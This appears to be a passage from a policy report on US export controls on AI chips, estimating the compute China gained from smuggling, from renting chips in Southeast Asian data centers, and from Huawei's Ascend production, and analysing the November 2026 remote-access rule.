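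The *resale model* multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells, so it does not need an estimate of the detection rate. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle of these ranges (on a logarithmic scale) is about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. But the low ends give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million.

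For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range for the number of dealers and allowed for much larger sellers from April to July, when the H20 needed a license. The *Financial Times* had reported that over $1 billion in chips entered China illegally in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million of that. The model then adds chips that buyers bring in without a dealer, which Epoch AI puts at about 18%. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

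Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, which pick a random value for every uncertain input, calculate a total, and repeat this many times to show how likely different totals are. Epoch AI averaged the two models' results, giving more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities. Its final estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

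The final median is much closer to the resale figure, even though diversion had more weight, because both models occasionally produce huge totals that pull up the averages. If diversion gives 400,000 in one run and resale gives 2 million, even an average that favors diversion will be well above either model's median.

Averaging also narrows the interval, which would be fully justified only if the two models' errors were unrelated. The errors are probably related, since both models use five of the same cases as evidence. The chips in the *Financial Times* report may also be among those in the Supermicro indictment.

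### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade gap

Two earlier estimates were lower, though well within Epoch AI's range. The US think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS also used a model based on dealers and their sales to estimate that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added a projection for 2025.

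| Period | Earlier median (H100e) | Earlier 90% interval | Epoch AI median (H100e) | Epoch AI 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 13,000–599,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 176,000–565,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 194,000–1.3 million | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

(The medians for single years don't add up exactly to the median for both.)

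The estimates differ more in how powerful the smuggled chips were than in how many there were. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell family, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

The three estimates share sources, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started its projection from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its 2024 dealer numbers and most of its sales-per-dealer figures from CNAS, and all three draw on much of the same investigative journalism. If the reporters overestimated how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are too high.

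Customs records are a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since someone breaking Malaysian or American rules has good reason to deceive Malaysian customs but much less reason to deceive Chinese customs.

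At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for all routes. This makes very low estimates harder to believe. Adding this figure to the others would be a mistake, though, because it could include chips from the cases already on Epoch AI's list.

The trade gap could also have innocent causes. Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match exactly, for example because one records where goods were made and the other where they went next. Customs codes alone also can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* pointed out about Taiwan's exports.

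### How much the smuggled chips help

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is three times the computing power of all the H20s that China imported legally before April 2025. It is roughly a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025, though that share would be about a fifth at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end. It is only about 3% of the world's total, and is comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time.

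Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories, so the smuggled chips increased its supply by about 55%. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, smuggling gave Chinese developers the equivalent of just under six months of growth, or about three to 11 months across the interval for the smuggling estimate.

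This conversion is crude. If China's legal supply grows more slowly than the world's, the smuggled chips save it more time. Six months of growth in computing power also doesn't necessarily cut a developer's capability lag by six months, because the lag depends on how efficiently the developer trains its models too. Still, a three-month approval process is short enough for smuggling on this scale to matter.

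Smuggling also has to keep growing to have the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled between 2024 and 2025, growing slightly faster than global chip sales. To keep pace in 2026, smugglers would have had to move about 1.2 million H100e, more than eight times the alleged Supermicro diversion. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling. But Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments and the tripling of server prices in China have probably made it more profitable than ever.

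### Could one developer gather the chips?

A large training run needs thousands of well-connected chips, so 660,000 H100e scattered among hundreds of buyers would be much less useful for training than the same number in one data center.

Many of the known purchases are small. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A university can do useful research with a few dozen chips, and a company can serve a model to customers with a few hundred, but neither number is enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

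The alleged Supermicro shipments are different because they were complete servers in bulk. At the average price in that case, the $510 million worth that allegedly reached China in April and May of 2025 would be about 16,000 chips, equivalent to 29,000 H100s. These could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in around 40 days at peak speed, though in practice it would probably take three months or more. There is no public evidence that they all went to one buyer, but a well-funded developer could plausibly have bought them. It would then need fast networking equipment, a lot of electricity and a way to make repairs without the manufacturer's help. It wouldn't need to hide the site from local police, since China doesn't enforce American export law.

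Researchers have found signs that Chinese developers used Blackwell chips for some of their models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). These signs don't show how the developers got access to the chips, which they may have rented abroad.

Even a very successful smuggler would have trouble matching the compute at the largest American sites. The 141,000 H100e in the Supermicro case would be about 13% of the capacity that Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2, and the entire 660,000 would be 60%. Smuggling therefore probably does more to keep several Chinese developers competing than to put any of them in the lead. It weakens the controls on both tests for an approval-bound developer, the number of rivals and the lag of the best one, but it affects the number of rivals more.

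### Inspections and licenses

An obvious remedy is to give BIS more staff to check where chips end up. C4ADS also wants meaningful checks after the sale. The Megaspeed case suggests that slow inspections are a problem too, since the on-site inspection didn't take place until the year after the investigation began. By then the company had been importing chips for a long time, and inspectors can't recover chips that are already in China.

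Adding inspectors helps less if smugglers can fool them. According to the Supermicro indictment, Sun helped stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection after the real ones had gone to China. Sellers' checks can fail too. Epoch AI's list of diverted chips includes a $120 million order large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. BIS also needs the host country's permission and help, so a larger budget alone isn't enough.

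The threat of punishment has become more serious. The Justice Department reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration, and an 18-fold increase in fines across all export-control cases compared with the Biden years. But Chinese buyers and dealers are mostly beyond the department's reach, and a dealer who loses one supplier can look for another.

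In 2025, under US pressure, Malaysia introduced permits for exports of American AI chips. *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026, worth about US$13 million (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Fortune, 2026) describes another seizure in October. The two seizures together are worth less than 1% of the gap in the 2024–2025 trade data.

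In November, BIS went further and began requiring licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen. A license requirement lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave, which is much easier than finding the chips later. It also burdens honest buyers. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, days before the rule came out, bankers said about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled. If BIS has too few people to review the extra applications, legitimate projects will wait even longer.

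### Location verification

Another option is to have the chips themselves help prove where they are. In one version, a trusted server at a known location sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds round trip, it must be within 750 kilometers of the server, which is consistent with a data center in southern Malaysia and rules out mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Delaying the answer could only make the chip appear farther away.

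The method locates a chip only approximately, which is enough because the question is usually just whether the chip is in the wrong country. It depends on the chip keeping its secret key safe, because otherwise another device could answer in its place. A chip that never answers might be in China, behind a strict corporate firewall, or broken. BIS would have to decide how long a chip can go without answering before the owner faces an inspection, so the method reduces the need for inspectors but doesn't remove it.

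The Trump administration supports the idea and told officials to explore it in its AI Action Plan. In an October 30 letter, Senator Cotton's office (2025) urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to test such techniques on chips bound for Malaysia, and suggested faster customs clearance for shipments that use them. Faster clearance would give honest buyers something in return for the extra scrutiny.

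Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require location verification for exported advanced chips, but Congress had not passed it when he wrote to Lutnick.

Foreign customers may object that a chip that reports its location could leak other information too, or that the US government might later demand a way to switch it off. If they buy Chinese chips instead, the United States loses both the sale and the ability to track the hardware. This objection is weaker while Chinese chips are scarce and slower, but a legal requirement would last longer than the current shortage. (Other functions that governments might build into chips, such as limits on what they can train, raise the same worry more strongly.)

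Location verification would also do little about the hundreds of thousands of H100e that smugglers had probably moved to China by the end of 2025, because the chips' owners have no reason to install an update that reports their location. And it would not stop a company in Hangzhou from remotely training a model on chips that correctly report their location as Malaysia.

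## Renting restricted chips in other countries

A company in Hangzhou can train a model on Nvidia's best chips by renting them from a data center in Malaysia, sending its code and data over the internet, and downloading the finished weights a few months later. US law allowed this until November 2026. By then, Chinese developers had probably gained at least as much computing power from renting as from smuggling.

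### Why the shipping rules didn't cover renting

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology. A rented chip stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also treated the customer, rather than the cloud company, as the exporter. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that BIS's restrictions on particular goods, uses and buyers therefore didn't apply to a company that sold only computing time.

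The headquarters test also did not stop a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent from renting its chips to Chinese customers. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS could have restricted such rentals through conditions on chip export licenses, but historically had not. The AI Diffusion Rule would have blocked many of these rentals, according to TechSpot, but BIS never enforced it.

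### How training moved to Southeast Asia

Training is well suited to a distant site because no user is waiting for each step, whereas a chatbot's users notice the delay if the server is far away. As Fortune (2025) explained, a developer can therefore choose a place with cheap land and electricity, even if it is thousands of miles away.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they were using too much of its land, water and energy. Malaysia, whose state of Johor is next to Singapore, welcomed the industry. According to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025), Alibaba had already opened a data center in Malaysia in the late 2010s to serve local customers. Export controls later gave Chinese companies a second reason to be there. By August 2026, Chinese cloud companies and data-center operators were expanding across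 Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in the region, according to Tan. Tan also reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, worth about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). But in March, Aolani said it was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, or 4% of the planned value.

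Renting abroad also gets around Beijing's restrictions. A Chinese company that can't get permission to import H200s can rent better chips in Johor, and it doesn't need to find the electricity for them in China.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the main estimate, which ranges from about 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The range is wide because its two ends measure different things.

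To get the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that cloud companies had set aside for American frontier developers leaves 11 million, and sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers brings the total down to about 9 million. This is roughly all the computing power that a Chinese company could try to rent, and China would get all of it only if nobody else rented any.

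The lower figure is based on the deals journalists have uncovered. King thinks the real amount is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate, but stresses that nobody outside the cloud companies knows. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American providers what share of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

ChinaTalk made its own estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation. It assigned a range to each known or suspected cluster, most importantly one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, and then multiplied the total to account for undiscovered rentals. The median was 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The agreement with King's lower figure is only weak confirmation, because both estimates depend on press reports about deals in the same region.

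One campus in Johor could change these numbers considerably. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes its growth from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to about 584,000 in October 2026. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. If the chips all served Chinese customers and King's sources had missed them, her lower estimate would nearly double. The campus wouldn't count if the chips served other customers.

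China had about 1.86 million H100e within its borders at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's estimates of its legal, domestic and smuggled chips. Chips rented abroad would add 36% to that by King's lower figure and 55% by ChinaTalk's median. At the growth rate used above for smuggling (2.5-fold a year), this would give Chinese developers the equivalent of about four to six months of growth, or almost two years by King's upper figure.

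ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong for a training run that stays within one data center, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their best models this way. The delay matters much more when a run is spread across several distant sites. China's rules on sending personal data abroad are probably a bigger problem, since they can stop a company from using its own users' data to train models overseas.

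### The November 2026 rule

On November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a 132-page rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. BIS stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. (Under Executive Order 14434, the government now uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

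The rule's new section 744.24 restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent to certain customers, but the rule doesn't classify renting out a chip as an export. If a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, whoever ships the chips must now work through several questions.

The section applies if the data center will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. This test depends on where the customer is based, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

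The threshold for the customer's use is 12 million TPP, which the 1,000 H100s exceed at about 15.8 million. The total includes computing power at "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by putting 500 chips in each of two buildings and running them as one system.

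The seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the planned use when it ships the chips. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is very likely, and a seller can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers. But a seller that made a reasonable effort and was deceived has a defense.

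If the answer to all three questions is yes, the seller must apply for a license, and BIS decides case by case. The usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts doesn't apply.

The section also covers later changes in who rents the chips. If the Malaysian company first rents its chips to a bank in Kuala Lumpur and then rents them to a Chinese developer instead, it needs a license even though the chips never move. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips at the time of the change, including a company that bought them secondhand.

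Data centers that were already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This penalty suits BIS because it can't easily remove chips from a data center in Johor, but it can block the owner from getting the next generation of chips.

Companies don't need a license for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks products in an online shop or videos on social media, because BIS considers these less of a threat. This is a big concession to companies like ByteDance, since TikTok relies on recommendations. The exemption is also hard to police, because a cluster used to rank videos could later be used to train a language model, and the operator would have to notice the change.

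A separate part of the rule requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly, are filed. The exemption applies only to this part of the rule. Oracle could therefore receive chips in Johor without a country license, but its supplier would still need a license under section 744.24 if the supplier knew that Oracle would rent more than 12 million TPP of them to ByteDance.

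### What a developer can do below the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

For the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips. All the larger deals described above are well over it. (The INF Tech figure assumes that its Blackwell chips were as fast as B200s.)

| Customer | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
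|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance (planned) | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

To see what 758 H100s can do, take their 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assume that they achieve 40% of it, a fairly typical rate in training:

758 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

A run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run, would then take 1.1 × 10^7 seconds, or just over four months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten and a half years. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut both times by up to half without using any more TPP, because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, and doubling the speed while halving the bit length leaves it unchanged.

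The threshold therefore lets a small developer legally train a respectable model but rules out a training run near the frontier. It could put the strongest Chinese developers further behind without forcing out many of the weaker ones.

By the same arithmetic, 2,300 B200s could match the DeepSeek-V3 run in 18 days and complete 10^26 FLOP in about a year and a half. That is too slow for the frontier, but only by a factor of perhaps five or ten for a run of that size. An argument reported by Tan overstates this gap. It holds that the whole problem is smaller than it looks because a customer like INF Tech has orders of magnitude too few chips to train a new frontier model.

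### Splitting the work among several sites

A developer might try to rent 750 H100s from each of 30 unrelated companies. Together the chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over four months, if they worked as efficiently as one cluster.

Thirty separate data centers wouldn't train a model as well as one large one, because connections between distant sites are slow. Developers can let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, but this usually makes the training less efficient. Connecting the sites could also make them "linked" data centers, since the definition includes digital links. But the customer could connect them over the ordinary internet, and the 30 operators might not know. Enforcing the rule would then depend on someone noticing that 30 customers with different names were really one.

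Much of a developer's work doesn't require its sites to be connected. It can run a different experiment at each of 30 sites, or have a model write trial answers at all of them and bring only the answers back for training. It could also train 30 separate models the size of DeepSeek-V3. A limit per site therefore restricts a developer's largest training run more than its total computing power, and the total has become more important as developers use more of it to generate trial answers and serve customers.

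### Data centers in the United States

The rule almost certainly doesn't cover data centers in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the words "wherever located", but a license is required only when someone exports chips, ships them between foreign countries or transfers them within a foreign country. An Nvidia sale to a data center in Texas is none of these, even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. The rule's summary also refers to "overseas data centers".

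A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Johor could therefore try to rent the same chips in Texas. Tan thinks some probably rent in the United States already, though less information is available about this. He suspects that most prefer other countries because American intelligence agencies have more power to monitor American data centers. That preference may weaken if the rule makes data centers outside the United States hard to rent.

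The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would deal with both by redefining exports to include remote access. BIS could then restrict rentals directly, wherever the data center is. Cloud companies would have to check that their customers were unrestricted or licensed, and BIS could seek civil and criminal penalties against companies that didn't. The bill wouldn't prohibit any rental by itself, because BIS would first have to write regulations under it.

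A 2024 version of the bill passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed a revised version by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. That version had not become law when BIS issued its own rule ten months later.

A data-center operator challenging the rule could cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions and argue that the House would have had no reason to vote for the bill if BIS already had the power. BIS's best answer is that it is still regulating chips and only considering what the buyer will do with them, as it does in many other export rules. That answer is strong for new shipments but weaker for a data center that bought its chips legally years ago and is still serving the same customer.

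Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". BIS used its authority under a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual notice and comment, so the industry had no chance to object beforehand. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and the firm expects the main issues to include the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites.

### Checking the customers

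Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud companies already bill by usage, so they can see how much compute each account consumes. It is much harder to find out who is behind the account. A Chinese developer can rent through a shell company in Singapore and hide its location with a virtual private network. If it uses several such companies, each may stay below the usage threshold.

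In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain transactions, according to a summary reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the government had to think about chips in American data centers as well as those it stopped from leaving the country (Nover, *Enter the cloud wars*). In 2026, ChinaTalk was still urging the government to put the proposal into effect. The proposal would not have covered a Malaysian cloud company that bought its own chips, since such a company is neither American nor a reseller.

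The November rule requires such a company to know its customers, but BIS has few ways to check whether it does. Tan cites GAO assessments that the controls on physical chips had already strained BIS's resources. BIS must now also review licenses for five more countries and judge what happens inside data centers abroad. Tan suggests concentrating on companies on the Entity List and on customers above a certain size, which would at least keep the number of cases manageable.

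Even if BIS granted licenses generously, it would learn from honest applications how much computing power Chinese companies rent, which would narrow King's range considerably. Licensing could also reduce the computing power that a rival already has, which few other export controls can do. Unlike chips that have already reached China, rented chips stay with the operator, so if BIS refuses a license and the operator obeys, a Chinese developer can lose a working cluster within weeks.

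### Costs and reactions

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and a ban on selling a chip to a company is hard to defend if the company may rent the same chip in another country. The better objections to the rule are about its timing and side effects. Tan describes several in detail, although he expects some restriction on cloud access to be necessary eventually.

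One argument against cutting off rentals now is that the United States can do it only once, so it would give up a threat that might be more useful in a crisis. A cutoff would also give China another reason to build its own chips. Data-center owners might switch to Chinese hardware to avoid the paperwork, although Chinese chipmakers had few chips to export when Tan wrote in May. US agencies may also currently learn something about Chinese models from the companies that rent out the chips. Outsiders can't easily judge how useful that information is, and this argument applies much better to American cloud companies than to Malaysian ones.

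The five countries have the most to lose economically. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years, and American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The exemption for American companies gives them an advantage over local competitors, who need a license for every shipment of advanced chips. Tan predicted that governments in the region would resent American rules for buildings on their territory. Countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls under the rule, so these governments have good reason to complain quietly.

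China could respond much more forcefully. In 2025 it answered the US rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries with sweeping limits on rare-earth exports. Both sides then backed down in the trade truce. China makes 93% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need.

The rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). It came days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Because BIS reviews these licenses case by case, Trump could relax the policy in a trade deal without changing the rule.

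## Chips made in China

A Chinese developer that can't import, smuggle or rent enough Nvidia chips can still buy Chinese ones. Huawei designs the leading line, Ascend, which makes up about 80% of the computing power that Chinese chip designers produce. SMIC, China's leading foundry, manufactures the processors, and CXMT, the country's biggest memory maker, is trying to supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

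Huawei's contribution to China's supply depends on two quantities:

total compute = number of finished chips × performance per chip

In a September 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips that year, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and that Nvidia would make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By these estimates, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about one-seventh of the computing power, so its total is under 4% of Nvidia's. That share reaches 6% at the extremes of the study's confidence intervals.

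McGuire got a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in December 2025. He calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its share would fall from 4% to 2%.

All the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would together have less computing power than the 1.1 million H100e projected for Colossus 2 alone. But they would add 47% to the roughly 1.86 million H100e that China had within its borders at the end of 2025. At the growth rate used above for smuggling and renting, a 47% increase takes about five months. Huawei would need a full year to produce it, so Huawei alone can't keep Chinese developers' computing power growing as fast as the world's.

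### Processors without the best machines

SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older machines that print with longer-wavelength light and makes the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and can introduce errors. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%.

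China is trying to build its own EUV machines. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions reports that former ASML engineers built a prototype in a secure Shenzhen laboratory, partly from old ASML components. A prototype is still far from a machine that can run continuously in a factory, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to be ready until after 2030.

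SMIC also has to throw away many of the chips it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reported yields (the share of chips that work) of below 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC for 7-nanometer chips. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly across the silicon, then:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × die area)

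Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimeter die would have a yield of 12%.

This helps explain why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is weaker than the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025. McGuire took the drop in performance as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the phone chip's defect density, the smaller die would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, and each wafer would give more than three times as many good dies. Each finished chip is about a third slower, but a wafer would supply about twice as much computing power in total, so the weaker chip is a sensible choice if Huawei is short of good dies.

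By 2026, however, SMIC's capacity was probably not the main limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC would make more than enough Ascend dies by the end of 2025. One reason is that Japanese and Dutch equipment controls often came six months after the American ones or not at all, and Chinese companies placed rush orders in the meantime.

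### The dies from TSMC

TSMC in Taiwan made many of the processor dies in Huawei's earlier Ascend chips. US rules prohibited TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, but TSMC made them for a Chinese company called Sophgo, and they ended up with Huawei. Epoch AI describes Sophgo as a shell company and values the wafers at about $500 million. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies.

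Reverse engineering showed that the chips TSMC made for Sophgo matched those in the Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and said it had followed the rules. In July 2025 it was under investigation and faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion, according to Blablová and Rahman.

Each 910C needs two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025, and it cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in a 910C. The 2025 figure is therefore a poor measure of how many chips China could make by itself.

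Huawei's supply from TSMC may not have ended completely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make networking chips and server processors. This would leave more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend chips.

### The memory shortage

HBM supply currently limits Ascend production. Chinese companies anticipated the December 2024 controls and stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline for full compliance.

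At eight stacks per chip, those 7 million stacks would be enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 665,000 H100e before any losses in packaging. That is about as much computing power as the median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and Huawei may have gained it because of one month's notice.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It worked out Huawei's production for the year by adding up the sources of memory:

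| Chip | Memory | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM made in China | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

(The last column comes from each chip's peak speed, so it adds up to slightly less than the study's 880,000.)

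Only about 14% of the computing power depends on Chinese HBM. The estimate for smuggled memory is especially rough, since it comes from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, but half of Huawei's estimated production now uses it. The 950PR is mainly for reading a user's prompt. A model can process many tokens of the prompt at once, so this step involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. The chip is much less suited to writing the answer, because its memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second is less than half that of Nvidia's H20.

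China's production of HBM is starting slowly. In August, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*, in The Standard, relayed a report that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200. Two months later, only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report described in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). In tests, the chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

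No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as November 25, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). The estimate of 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high.

The shortage has also made Ascends more expensive. By September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, an increase of 20% to 50% in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. If the 950DT costs $37,000, the B300's advantage per dollar is more than sixfold in computing power and nearly twofold in bandwidth. The difference would be smaller for a Chinese buyer who pays a smuggler's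 markup for Nvidia chips.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

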